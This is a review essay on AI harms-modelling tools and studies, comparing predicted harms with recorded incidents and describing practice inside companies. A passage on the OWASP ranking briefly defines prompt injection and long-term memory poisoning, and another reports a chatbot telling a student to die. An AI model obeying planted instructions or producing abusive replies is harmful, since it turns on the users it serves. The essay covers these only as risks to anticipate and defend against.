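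People and GPT-3 produced similar numbers of distinct harms, and pooling their answers produced more. In the hiring example, either source alone produced an average of about 11 distinct types of harm per stakeholder, and the two together produced nearly 14. But the pooled set contained six completions instead of three, and more completions will usually include more types of harm. To show that mixing the sources helped, Buçinca and colleagues would have needed to compare the pooled set with six completions from a single source. Better evidence for combining them is that they tended to produce different harms. GPT-3 wrote more about poor service, lost opportunities and well-being, whereas people wrote more about legal trouble, reputations and stereotypes.

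The researchers then asked nine specialists in responsible AI to brainstorm harms alone before showing them the results. All nine found sensible harms that they thought they would have missed. One had forgotten paid content moderators and said, "I should have thought about them". These reactions are encouraging, but people are poor judges of what they would have thought of with more time or a colleague's help. The study had no comparison group of specialists who kept working without AHA!, so it cannot show how much the system added.

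AHA! also leaves out harm from systems that work as intended, because every column in its grid represents an error. The grid would omit the clinic's longer telephone waits, for example.

Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, keep the grid but change the columns. Theirs are sources of bias at different stages of development:

- Representation bias: the training data leave out part of the population.
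- Measurement bias: the developers use a poor stand-in for what they want to measure.
- Algorithmic bias: choices about the model's design produce uneven errors.
- Evaluation bias: the developers test the model on the wrong people or with the wrong metric.
- Deployment bias: an organisation uses the model in a setting or role it was not designed for.

ECHO turns each bias into a vignette for a particular stakeholder, and people and a language model then identify which harms could follow. Tantalaki and colleagues applied it to disease diagnosis and hiring, and found that the harms people expected from a given bias varied with the context. ECHO's advantage over AHA! is that each answer points to a decision the team can still change. For example, developers might design a chatbot to help a nurse sort messages, but a clinic might let it sort them without one. If patients expect this to harm them,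 the team knows which decision to revisit. However, these links between biases and harms record what people find plausible, and would need checking against real cases before anyone treated them as evidence that a bias causes a particular harm.

### Passing a plan between colleagues

Farsight and AHA! rely on one person to both understand the system and imagine its effects. In many companies, the engineer knows how the model works and a designer or product manager knows the users. *AI LEGO* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a web tool built to connect them. The engineer describes the planned system in blocks, one for each of eight stages from defining the problem to collecting feedback. Colleagues then go through the blocks with a checklist. The checklist items for the data block, for example, cover bias and privacy.

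The full version adds personas. A colleague describes someone the system might affect, or has a language model suggest such a person, and the model then writes that person's reaction to the plan. Wu et al. told the model to voice concerns without naming harms, so that the colleague still had to identify the harm. At the clinic, a simulated patient might worry that her husband will read the messages on their shared tablet. The product manager would then have to recognise that this could put the patient in danger.

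Eighteen practitioners formed six teams, each with a developer, a product manager and a user-experience designer. Each developer wrote three plans, and the other two members looked for harms in them. Every team used the full tool, a version without personas, and a Google Doc containing a table from Microsoft's harms modelling exercise, in separate rounds of about 15 minutes. The researchers varied the order of the tools between teams.

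People identified an average of 5.6 harms with the full tool, compared with 1.9 with the Google Doc. These averages come from only 12 people, because only the managers and designers searched for harms. Two authors rated the harms without knowing which tool each came from, and found no difference in severity. Wu and colleagues also report that harms found with the full tool were 15% more likely to occur. That figure deserves little weight because it comes from ratings on a four-point scale, where the median was 3 for both tools, and a higher rating is not the same as a higher probability.

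The study's conditions suited AI LEGO, a tool for passing on technical knowledge. The teammates had never met and worked in separate sessions, so they could not ask each other questions and had to rely on a written plan. In an office, a product manager with a Google Doc could ask the engineer where the training data came from. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their setup left little room for the exchanges of a real team.

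### Stories for people who think the exercise doesn't apply to them

In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) wanted to reach people who didn't already care about responsible AI (RAI), since those who volunteer for studies of it probably do. They had spent about 22 hours observing an organisation where a dedicated team supplied templates, training and coaching, yet most data scientists did the minimum. When asked about possible concerns, one immediately replied that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". The researchers suspected that news coverage had led people to associate responsible AI with race and gender, so anyone whose product involved neither felt exempt.

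One proposed tool is the "sticky story", a short account of an unexpected disaster caused by the reader's own product. In one example, a company uses AI to schedule lift maintenance. The system learns that hardly anybody uses the accessible lift and keeps postponing its repairs, until the one disabled employee who depends on it gets trapped for hours.

To write these stories, a language model lists stakeholders, including surprising ones, and drafts a story for each combination of stakeholder and harm. It then rewrites the drafts to be less predictable. The system groups similar stories, picks from the smallest groups to avoid clichés, adds concrete detail, and keeps the two stories with the most serious consequences.

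Nahar and colleagues advertised their experiment as a study of model evaluation in general and screened out many people who already had a strong interest in responsible AI. Each of the 29 participants completed two parts of Microsoft's impact assessment form for their own project. They all did one part without stories, and for the other part, some read two sticky stories while others read two ordinary stories of similar length that a language model had written from a single simple prompt.

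| Average per person | Ordinary stories: before | Ordinary stories: with stories | Sticky stories: before | Sticky stories: with stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 7.5 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm | – | 0.31 | – | 1.38 |

Since everybody worked without stories first, some of the improvement could come from practice. But practice would help both groups equally, so the difference between them is good evidence that the kind of story matters. The extra time is harder to interpret, because confusion also slows readers down. In the paper's introduction, Nahar and colleagues write of ten times more time, but people with sticky stories spent only twice as long as people with ordinary ones.

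One participant who worked on code generation first called the harms in that field "very low", spent two minutes on the first part and listed nothing. After reading the stories, this person still found them implausible but accepted that a model could work badly for programmers who don't write in English. The five participants who already championed responsible AI changed little, which fits the idea that the stories mainly help people who need persuading.

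Nahar and colleagues also wrote to 25 participants two months after the session to ask what they had done since, a kind of follow-up that is rare in this research. Nine replied. All six from the sticky-story group described changes to their work, such as recruiting more varied people for data collection, tightening safety checks on training data, or rewriting terms and conditions. Of the three from the other group, one vaguely intended to use AI more responsibly, one had changed nothing, and one had plans but had not acted on them. These replies are the only evidence in these studies about effects on products rather than on the lists of harms participants wrote. The evidence is very weak, because people who had done something were more likely to answer, and nobody checked whether the changes took place or reduced any harm.

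Sticky stories could also distort a team's priorities. The system is designed to select the most dramatic outcomes, and in a separate check its stories were slightly less relevant to the product than ordinary ones. A team that used such stories to begin a discussion would still need another method to find common, mild harms.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, tested whether stories could widen the range of harms people consider. They asked 45 participants, most with technical backgrounds, to fill in a model card for an imagined health product, such as a stress monitor. The card had space for benefits and harms. One group only filled in the card. A second group first read short stories about the product helping and hurting people, and a third also discussed the stories with simulated experts.

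In the group without stories, 79.1% of the harms fell into three of 17 categories: damage to health or well-being (32.3%), loss of a service or benefit (24.2%) and loss of privacy (22.6%). The other groups spread their answers more widely. Zhao and colleagues measured the spread with Shannon entropy, which is zero if every answer falls into one category and rises as answers become more evenly distributed. It was 2.33 without stories, 2.93 with stories and 3.70 with stories and discussion, equivalent to answers spread evenly over about 5, 8 and 13 categories.

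A wider spread of harms across categories isn't always an improvement. Privacy and well-being may be the main dangers of a stress monitor, and someone could score very well by adding one far-fetched harm in every category. Participants may also have remembered some harms from the stories rather than imagining them. A sample simulation in the paper involves a stress monitor that flags "possible emotional masking" in a patient from a particular culture, and participants later mentioned "masking of feelings" and "the lack of cultural context". Wang and colleagues reduced this problem in the Farsight study by testing people on a new product after taking the tool away.

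Still, this experiment comes closest to comparing documentation with harms modelling. The first group worked like a team filling in a model card at the end of a project. The others did some structured thinking about harms before writing, and their cards covered more. If that result holds for real teams, harms modelling helps them think of potential harms, which they can then record in the model card.

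### Whether a language model should do the imagining

All of these tools use a language model, but researchers disagree about how much it should do. The argument for relying on a model is that teams overlook stakeholders, while a model can propose thirty in a few seconds. Its output also isn't affected by tiredness or discomfort with unpleasant subjects. One of the specialists who tried AHA! had seen reviews suffer because a key person was absent or everyone was tired, and called a systematic tool "really essential".

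The objection is that a team might accept the model's list without thinking. Another of those specialists wondered whether it was better to have a complete assessment copied from the tool or to have people "learn to flex this muscle". Zhao and colleagues argue more forcefully that automated methods can distance people from ethical reasoning. Their experiment doesn't test this claim, because no group received a ready-made list of harms. They also use language models to produce their stories and simulated experts, so they object to having a model supply the conclusions rather than to using the technology at all.

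The strongest evidence against this worry comes from the unaided task in the Farsight study. If the tool had made people lazy, they should have done worse on this task, but they did better. Some participants had built on the tool's suggestions. One saw that both online moderators and hate groups looking for recruits might use the toxicity classifier, and inferred that moderators could receive death threats from groups who felt censored. Far-fetched suggestions also helped some people. One was that scammers might use a mathematics tutor to explain investment schemes to victims, which some participants found useless and others interesting.

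However, people took that test immediately after using the tool, and they knew someone was watching. The worry about lost skill concerns how well people work alone after they have done dozens of assessments.

People can end up copying a tool's output, as happened with the ordinary stories in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues. A language model wrote these stories from a simple prompt, and a busy team would get the same kind of text by asking a chatbot for possible harms. People skimmed the stories and then listed slightly fewer harms than they had without help. One participant asked, "can I just copy and paste it", and another wrote only that the harm was as the scenarios described. A language model also wrote the stories that made people stop and think, so what the model produces and what it leaves for the reader to do seem to matter more than whether a team uses one.

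The number of harms these tools generate is a separate problem. If the clinic's team listed ten stakeholders and 16 types of error, a system like AHA! would produce 160 vignettes, and three completions for each would give the team 480 harms to read. Several specialists warned Buçinca and colleagues that the work would shift from thinking of harms to sorting them. One thought a long list could help, because a manager might fund legal work after seeing 700 legal problems. But a list that long could also make the fatal mistake hard to find among hundreds of minor ones, and the experiments give little reason to trust anyone's severity ratings to identify it.

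A team may also inherit a model's blind spots. GPT-3 wrote less about stereotypes than people did, so a team that relied on it alone would probably have discussed them less. GPT-3 and the model behind Farsight are now very old, and newer models should make fewer irrelevant suggestions. Better suggestions won't settle the dispute, though, because people have less reason to question a list that looks complete.

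Buçinca and colleagues recommend using AHA! mainly as a second check, after the team has tried to find harms itself. This seems right for most teams, and it fits with the precaution of writing down one's own ideas before opening a published taxonomy. Some of the specialists preferred to give the tool to inexperienced teams at the start, because those teams "are struggling with starting from basically zero". But such a team could spend ten minutes trying without help and then use the tool. No experiment described here has compared the two orders, although it would be easy to do.

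### Small groups, short tasks and invented products

The samples were small. Farsight's main comparison had 14 people for each kind of help, and AI LEGO's had 12 people in total. Small experiments can detect large effects, and these effects were large. But small studies that find an effect often overestimate its size, so a team that adopts AI LEGO shouldn't expect to find three times as many harms.

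The tasks also lasted only 10 to 25 minutes, which favours a tool that produces suggestions at once over a guide that people have to read first. Microsoft intends its exercise for groups, but participants in these experiments worked alone from extracts, with a time limit. Neither the Farsight study nor the AI LEGO study included a group that worked on the same product for the same time without help, so the results can't show whether Microsoft's guide is better than no help. They do suggest that a document full of questions is an unappealing way to present the exercise, which could lead people to rate harms modelling poorly even if they see the point of it.

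Except in the sticky-stories experiment, participants worked on products that someone else had invented. They had no past users or complaints to draw on, and no launch date to meet. This could make them worse at finding harms, because they knew little about the setting, or more candid, because finding a serious problem had no consequences for them. An engineer whose bonus depends on a launch may foresee a harm but prefer not to record it.

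Four of Farsight's seven raters and both of AI LEGO's had co-written the papers, so they had a stake in the results. The raters did not know which tool each harm had come from, which helps guard against bias, but this safeguard may have been imperfect in the Farsight study because text written by a language model can be easy to recognise. In each of these experiments, the tool's designers also ran the test, chose what to compare the tool with and asked participants how much they liked it, so participants may have answered favourably out of politeness.

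Wu and colleagues adapted their scenarios from real cases in the AI Incident Database, removed the names and made sure that participants did not recognise the cases. They report how many harms participants listed, but not whether the lists included the harm that had actually happened. Checking this would have been a better test, and it was possible because they knew what had gone wrong in each case.

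## Comparisons of predicted harms with recorded harms

A team can write a long and varied list of harms and still leave out the one that happens. Researchers can look for such gaps by sorting predicted and recorded harms into the same categories and comparing each category's share. If privacy makes up 3% of predictions and 8% of recorded harms, predictors may be neglecting it. This doesn't require access to any company, because thousands of predictions and incidents are public. But comparing developers in general with incidents in general can't show whether a particular team foresaw the harm its own product caused.

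### The AI Model Risk Catalog

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the harms that developers and researchers predicted with recorded harms. The developers' predictions came from model cards on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. The researchers' predictions came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which then held 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. The recorded harms came from the AI Incident Database, which in January 2025 contained 869 incidents drawn from 4,406 media reports.

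Hugging Face had about 460,000 model cards in July 2024. Only 64,116 had a section on risks or limitations, and most of those sections were unfilled templates, which left 9,668 cards that named any risk. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 37,401 mentions of risks and rewrite each as a short phrase, such as "Underperforms on non-English languages". They then removed repeats, first with software and later by hand, leaving 2,863 distinct risks.

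Rao and colleagues also used GPT-4o to sort developers' risks and the incidents into the MIT repository's seven categories. GPT-4o classified each item three times, and they kept a category only if it came up at least twice. MIT's researchers had already sorted their own list by hand, and GPT-4o matched their choices 83% of the time.

The last column below uses newer counts of incidents from the same database, as classified by MIT's AI Incident Tracker. The counts cover 1,498 incidents and come from *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026).

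| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents to January 2025 | Incidents to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 40% with the next row | 27% | 16% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 37% | 40% with the row above | 24% | 21% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% | 38% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% | 7% |
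| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | under 2% | 18% | 4% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about harms that models cause without deliberate misuse. Bias and technical failure made up more than 80% of their mentions of risk and 51% of recorded incidents up to January 2025, so these concerns were reasonable but came at the expense of others. Developers under-predicted malicious use the most. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of incidents, including the use of deepfake videos to cheat Canadian immigrants out of thousands of dollars. Developers also under-predicted privacy and security harms, misinformation, overreliance, and socioeconomic harms, though by fewer percentage points.

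Researchers' coverage of malicious use was closer to its share of recorded incidents, but misinformation's share of their coverage was less than half its share of incidents. They wrote about environmental damage and socioeconomic harms, such as growing inequality and concentrated power, far more than the recorded incidents would suggest.

Even when developers mentioned something relevant to misuse, they were sometimes too vague to help. One card for a text-to-video model lists the risk "outputs realistic faces" without saying who could be harmed. Microsoft's sentence pattern for misuse would have led the developer to write something like "a scammer could imitate a relative on a video call and ask for money", which at least suggests who needs protection.

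### Shares of a list are not forecasts

The developers' percentages measure how much they wrote about each kind of harm, not how often they expected it. If a card lists eight kinds of bias and has one line about fraud, fraud makes up 11% of its risks. If half of the model's later incidents were frauds, fraud would appear under-predicted, even though the developer had named it. Because the percentages must add up to 100, a developer who describes bias in more detail also appears to care less about every other harm.

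Copied model cards distort the developers' shares further. Rao and colleagues counted all 37,401 mentions, including repeats, reasoning that several papers or news reports can also describe the same risk or harm. But the 9,668 cards had at most 2,672 different risk sections, probably because people who adapt a model often keep its card. A popular model's card can therefore count many times, whereas the incident database groups all reports of an event into one incident.

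The predictions and the incidents also concern different products. Most of the models on Hugging Face are language models, whereas the incident database includes a warehouse robot that ruptured a can of bear spray and injured workers. A model card is a poor substitute for a harms model, because harms modelling starts from a particular use and the people it affects, and someone who uploads a model often doesn't know what others will build with it. A company might even have an excellent private list of harms and publish an empty card. These gaps are therefore evidence about documentation, and only indirectly about harms modelling.

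The result also depends on the categories used. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) applied a different scheme to an AI incident database and classed more than half of the cases as failures of model reliability. The closest category in the Catalog, system safety, accounted for 24%.

Two classifiers can produce different results even when they use the same categories. Rao and colleagues put about 35 of 869 incidents (4%) under socioeconomic and environmental harms. Seventeen months later the database was much larger, but MIT's classifier had put only 24 incidents in that category. The two classifiers most likely sorted borderline cases differently. When categories are this small, classifying a few dozen incidents differently can halve or double a category's share.

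Timing also affects the comparison. In an earlier version of its tracker, MIT attributed 35% of all incidents to malicious actors, but 57% of those from 2025. Developers who wrote their cards by July 2024 would have had to predict an increase in deepfake fraud that was still under way.

Counting incidents also gives a fake celebrity advertisement the same weight as a death. Weighting incidents by severity would be better if people could agree on severity. Two experts independently rated ten incidents for the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), and their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those harms had already happened, so a team rating harms that haven't happened yet can hardly expect to agree more closely.

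### Harms that stay out of the news

The incident database relies on volunteers who submit reports, mostly from the news. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *incident overview* warns that this inevitably biases the sample and that trends in it are only indicative. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, describes a bias towards sudden events that lead to legal action or make a good story, and away from harms that are slow, private or so common that people consider them normal. For example, a patient whose controlling partner learned of her pregnancy from the clinic's chatbot would have good reason not to tell a journalist.

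*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that AI harms are so under-reported that database counts are probably a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. These counts can show that a type of harm occurs, but they can misstate its share of all harms. If AI caused 100 frauds and 1,000 losses of privacy in a year, and journalists reported half of the frauds but only one in a hundred of the privacy losses, the database would contain 50 frauds and 10 privacy losses. Fraud would then make up 83% of the recorded harms, although it was only 9% of those that occurred.

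We can calculate how strong the bias would have to be to explain each gap in the Catalog. If malicious use made up only 4% of real harms, as in developers' cards, a malicious incident would have to be nearly seven times as likely as any other to enter the database. If socioeconomic and environmental harms made up 18%, as in researchers' lists, they would have to be about one-fifth as likely as other harms to enter it.

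A fivefold bias against socioeconomic harms is easy to believe, because reporters can't photograph a decline in the quality of jobs or say what day it happened. MIT found no more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year. Rao and colleagues therefore treat researchers' interest in these harms as far-sighted, and the low count is no reason for a team to drop them from its list. A sevenfold bias towards malicious use is harder to believe. Deepfakes attract journalists, but many victims of fraud are too embarrassed to come forward. Developers therefore probably do neglect malicious use, even if the exact numbers are unreliable.

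### Harms that somebody prevented

Good harms modelling should lead teams to prevent some of the harms they predict, which makes those predictions wrong. *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction* (Katzman, Dillahunt and Green, 2025) describes a team that foresees a harm and acts to prevent it. The harms modelling succeeds even though the forecast is wrong, because the harm never happens.

OWASP, a software security organisation, publishes a ranking of the main risks to products built on language models, based largely on practitioners' votes. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026), who help lead that project, compared a ranking from the votes of about 29 practitioners with one from 6,639 recorded incidents. Agreement between the two rankings was 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance, and the margin of error included 0.

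Practitioners ranked prompt injection first among 20 candidate risks, but it came 12th in the incident ranking. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read. Lambros and Wilson think successful attacks are rare in the record because developers actively defend against them. Practitioners ranked the poisoning of a model's long-term memory fourth, but it came 16th in incidents, probably because the threat is too new to have caused many recorded incidents. A team that set its priorities by incident counts would put less effort into defending against both.

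Misinformation showed the opposite pattern, ranking second in incidents and 13th in the vote. This fits Rao and colleagues' finding that experts pay it too little attention. However, the software that sorted the incidents did not reliably distinguish misinformation from other abuses of AI, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Prevention could also explain part of developers' apparent over-prediction of bias, because some developers who worried about bias may have fixed their models before release. Developers may also worry about bias too much, and the shares would look the same either way. Katzman and colleagues would judge a team by how it looked for harms, what it wrote down and what it did next. This is fairer to a team that prevented harm, but a careful process can still produce a poor list of harms, which only a comparison with events would reveal.

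### Companies matched with their own incidents

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) avoids one weakness of the Catalog by checking each company's warnings against its own incidents. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must describe risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers matched 18,229 filings from 328 companies with incidents from three public databases. For 1,901 incidents, they could check whether the company had disclosed that type of risk, out of 24 types, before the incident and whether it did so in its next filing.

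| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 |
| Only after | 99 |
| Only before | 7 |
| Never | 950 |

Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation or damage to the news media. A company that mentions many risks will match some incidents by chance, so Allmendinger and colleagues estimated this effect by shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year. Companies had warned in advance of 1% of these social harms, compared with the 29% expected by chance.

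The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Some of this improvement required little effort from companies, though, since almost half of the valid matches were to a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole.

Securities filings are even further from harms models than model cards are, because companies write them for investors. If a danger to the public costs a company nothing, the company has no reason to include it, however well its staff understand it. The filings made after incidents are strong evidence of this. Companies had failed to disclose the risk type beforehand for 1,049 incidents, and for 950 of those they still left it out of the next filing, when they no longer needed foresight to identify it. Developers may also leave fraud out of model cards because they consider it the user's responsibility, even though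 they have thought of it.

### Failures of imagination

*Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) suggests that people often miss harms because they picture the future too narrowly. In 2020 the AI conference NeurIPS began asking authors to describe the possible harms of their research, and Boyarskaya and colleagues read 35 of the resulting papers.

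Some authors considered only benefits to companies or governments, or assumed that "harm" meant war or mass disaster. Others thought their work was too theoretical to hurt anyone, or used the statement to promote it. One group predicted that a failure of their method would confuse engineers but have no "negative ethical or societal consequences". Some papers did better, including one that considered the low-paid online workers who review data.

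Boyarskaya and colleagues recommend considering, in context, what a system lets people do, how its output could hurt someone, and who is affected, including those who never use it. They don't report how often each bad habit occurred, so their paper can't show how common the problem is. Some of the habits also have little to do with a lack of imagination, since an author who says that any misuse would be the fault of users has already imagined the misuse.

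One of the incidents in the study by Allmendinger and colleagues makes a good test of the argument. In November 2024, Google changed its search algorithms, and independent news outlets in Turkey lost 60–80% of their traffic. The loss put their income at risk, and press freedom with it. (Incident databases contain allegations as well as established facts.) Google's parent company, Alphabet, had not disclosed this type of risk beforehand and did not do so in its next filing. If a team had modelled harms before changing the algorithms, the steps might have gone like this:

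| Step | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Describe the purpose and uses | Nothing; people who search for news still get a page of results |
| List stakeholders | The outlets, if the team looks beyond people who search and thinks about small publishers separately from large ones |
| Write a sentence for each harm | "If the new ranking works as intended, small news outlets could lose most of their readers" |
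| Check a list of harm types | Economic loss for the outlets, and damage to public debate |
| Rate the harms | A low priority; the harm is severe for a few organisations, and its probability is a guess |
| Red-team the system | Probably nothing, because no single page of results looks wrong |
| Try the change on a small share of searches | A fall in traffic, if someone measures it for each group of outlets |

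Listing stakeholders is the step most likely to catch this harm, which supports Boyarskaya and colleagues. They mention content producers, such as musicians on Spotify, as a group that designers can overlook. The grid in AHA! covers only errors, so it could miss the outlets.

But the team could easily overlook the harm again when it rates the list. A few outlets are a tiny fraction of the people and businesses that depend on Google, and threats to press freedom are hard to rate on a five-point scale. The team would need a rule that protects small groups from severe losses, or someone with the authority to insist on protecting them, because more imagination wouldn't solve this problem.

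In another incident that month, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. A failure to imagine the harm had even less to do with this incident, because Alphabet's filings covered this type of risk before and after it, and any team working on a chatbot would think of abusive replies. The failure must have come later, in testing or safeguards.

The table's author already knew the outcome, and so knew what to look for. A fairer test would be to give several teams a description of the planned change without its outcome, then count how many list the outlets and how many still have them near the top after rating.

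### Following one product

No study appears to have compared the harms listed for an individual AI product before release with those recorded afterwards. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as still nascent. Medicine is ahead in making such comparisons. The British radiotherapy centre whose FMEA had missed 13 of 38 recorded incidents could discover this only because it had both a dated list of predictions and its own incident log.

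The clinic could do the same with its chatbot. It would stop changing its list of harms on launch day, then spend a year logging injuries, complaints, near misses and nurses' corrections. It would also have to phone some patients who had stopped using the chatbot, because people who stop without complaining don't appear in any log. Someone outside the team would then check each event against the list. If a nurse found an emergency in the routine queue during her two-hourly check and the patient recovered, that would count as a correct prediction, even though a news-based database would not include it.

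## Interviews and field studies inside companies

Companies rarely give outside researchers access to their AI systems, lists of harms or logs, so researchers mostly study harms exercises by interviewing the people who do them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. "Responsible AI" is the usual industry name for work on fairness, privacy, safety and similar concerns, and harms modelling is a small part of it.

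Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Surveys appear in 28 and workshops in 26, and some studies used more than one method. In three studies, researchers watched people at work, and only two included a controlled experiment. Research like this can explain in detail why people find the work hard but offers very little evidence on whether the work prevents harm.

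The review covers the search for harms mainly under fairness testing, which checks whether a system works worse for some groups. Up to about 2022, researchers often found that teams had no routine for this and reacted only after outsiders complained. Some employers told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for bias. Since 2023, more studies describe teams that consider whom a system could disadvantage while still defining the problem, so companies seem to look for this kind of harm earlier than they used to. The review has much less on other kinds, such as the clinic's longer telephone waits.

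Training has not kept up, and in more than 120 of the studies even people assigned to responsible AI work lacked the expertise for it. Some ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without knowing what the measures meant. Others tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex, which often fails because other data can reveal a person's sex. More than 120 studies also report that companies put building and launching products ahead of this work, and start-ups had even less time and money for it than large companies.

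Companies consult outsiders more than they did before 2022, but usually after the main features already exist. Outside experts are expensive and have little time. In two of the studies, teams wanted experts to help evaluate a model but gave up because they lacked the budget and time. Similarly, a nurse who has answered the clinic's phone for ten years would know what the team needs to hear but have little time to help because she has patients to see.

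A finding that appears in 120 studies is weaker evidence than 120 independent findings would be, because many of these researchers set out to learn about challenges, interviewed similar people at similar companies and read one another's papers. All nine reviewers had published studies of this kind, and five work at Microsoft Research. Still, the complaints about time and priorities persisted for six years across many jobs and several countries, so they are probably accurate.

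### 107 assessments at an audio-streaming company

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (Ashar, Ginena and colleagues, 2024) uses a rarer source than interviews, the assessment forms that teams filled in at a large music and podcast streaming platform available in more than 180 countries. In 2021 the company wrote central requirements for teams that build algorithms, and it later had those teams complete impact assessments. Each product team worked with a trained representative, who helped with a form of more than two dozen questions, reviewed the answers and turned them into a work plan. The questions covered realistic worst cases, tests for unequal outcomes, changes the team had already made and anything that made testing difficult.

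Ashar and colleagues analysed 107 completed forms, each for a different system, and added eight interviews with engineers, product leaders and representatives.

Many of the concerns involved musicians and podcasters losing opportunities. One system automatically compiled an artist's best tracks, but only for artists who had a minimum number of tracks. Rankings that favour popular artists could make it harder for new ones to find listeners. An editor's decision to leave out some genres could be built into an algorithm, which would then keep excluding them. Teams also worried about financial harms, such as an error cancelling a genuine customer's subscription or some groups of listeners paying more than others for the same service.

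Other concerns were about how the platform portrays or serves people. A system might recommend a podcast in a region where listeners find it offensive, or link musicians with artists they have nothing in common with. Recommendations could be worse in countries where the company had just launched, because it had little data on listeners there. People who searched in languages other than English might get poorer results.

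These harms are specific and believable, and a general list such as Microsoft's would not have included the one about the minimum number of tracks. The teams had more trouble with what came next. Ashar and colleagues sorted the obstacles into three groups, and the clinic could easily run into all three.

| Obstacles | What the streaming teams reported | A similar problem at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
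| Technical and methods | No agreed way to measure fairness, no baseline for comparison and no threshold for acting; some systems must respond within a tenth of a second, which limits the possible analysis | The team counts missed emergencies but has never agreed how many would make it switch the chatbot off |
| Infrastructure and operations | Old systems inherited from other teams, too little data for tests, and unclear boundaries of responsibility between connected systems | The company that supplies the model updates it, and the clinic finds out afterwards |
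| Resourcing and prioritisation | Too little time and too few engineers; problems that teams had found themselves lost out to other commitments | Someone has to read routine messages every two hours, and the budget doesn't include another nurse |

Most of these obstacles arise after a team has identified a harm. The main exception is the complexity of the connected systems, because teams that saw only their own part couldn't always foresee the effect on listeners. The experimental tools that help people list more harms would therefore have solved only a small part of this company's problem. Its teams wanted thresholds, worked examples from colleagues and someone to decide which problems to address first.

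The study does not report how many teams raised each concern or met each obstacle. The forms also went to colleagues who checked compliance, so an employee with a serious worry might have preferred to mention it in person. Nobody checked whether the harms on the forms were happening.

### What people count as a harm

In *Beyond Templates*, De Miguel Velazquez (2025) argues that people who design such forms wrongly assume that everyone understands "harm" the same way. Practitioners may bring assumptions from their own lives, their employers and the news. While teaching AI ethics at a prominent AI organisation, De Miguel Velazquez noticed that some practitioners worried mostly about artificial general intelligence and competition with China, while others thought bias and overreliance were more urgent, a disagreement that resembled one in the media.

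*Beyond Templates* is a doctoral research proposal that plans a survey and interviews but has no results from them, so the classroom anecdote is its only direct evidence about practitioners' assumptions. It also cites its author's earlier finding that 69% of real-world AI harms arise in interactions between people and AI, although fewer than 10% of safety evaluations cover such interactions. A team that thinks of harm as a model giving a wrong answer would miss the case of the man with the stomach ache, because the chatbot sorted his message correctly.

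Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2024) provide better evidence of confusion in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*. They interviewed 25 computing researchers with experience at 12 technology companies, two of whom had since moved to universities. Twenty-three confused harm to society with ordinary research ethics, such as protecting study participants. Even some who worked on responsible AI made this mistake. One described how a team had protected its participants' privacy, then realised that colleagues had been mixing up the two ideas in project meetings.

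Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, found a different bias among 35 IBM developers who built AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. Each developer ranked five risks they had already called relevant to their product. They prioritised risks that could stop the agent from doing its job, cause failures after launch, put off users or break the law. They paid less attention to wider effects such as job losses.

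Developers' concern about privacy depends on who might complain. Lee and colleagues found that developers paid little attention to privacy as a harm to the public, yet 14 of the 35 worried that an agent could leak personal or company information. One ranked such leaks highly because clients always asked about them. If a form only has a box marked "harms", one developer may write about clients' data, another about job losses and a researcher about consent forms, and a reviewer could mistake each for a complete answer.

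### Between the list and the product

Teams can identify harms too late to prevent them. Deng, Barocas and Vaughan interviewed 25 researchers, one of whom had written a paper about the limitations of models that describe images in words. By the time the paper came out, the product team had already built the work into new features to meet a quarterly target. At least 16 of the 25 said they start thinking about a paper's societal impact statement only when the deadline is close. By then the research is finished, and they can't easily change it to prevent the harms they describe.

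Ownership of risks is another weak point. Fifteen of the 35 IBM developers described their responsibility for risks as limited, either because another team had built the component or because they thought the risk lay outside their job. One engineer tried to make the agent's behaviour as consistent as possible and considered anything beyond that "basically the organization's responsibility". Several of the industry researchers thought that product teams should deal with any harm from their research. If everyone reasons this way, nobody fixes the harm, even though each position is reasonable by itself. A researcher may not know how a product will use the work, and an engineer doesn't set company policy. Microsoft's 2022 form has no field for an owner, which makes it easier for everyone to leave a harm to someone else.

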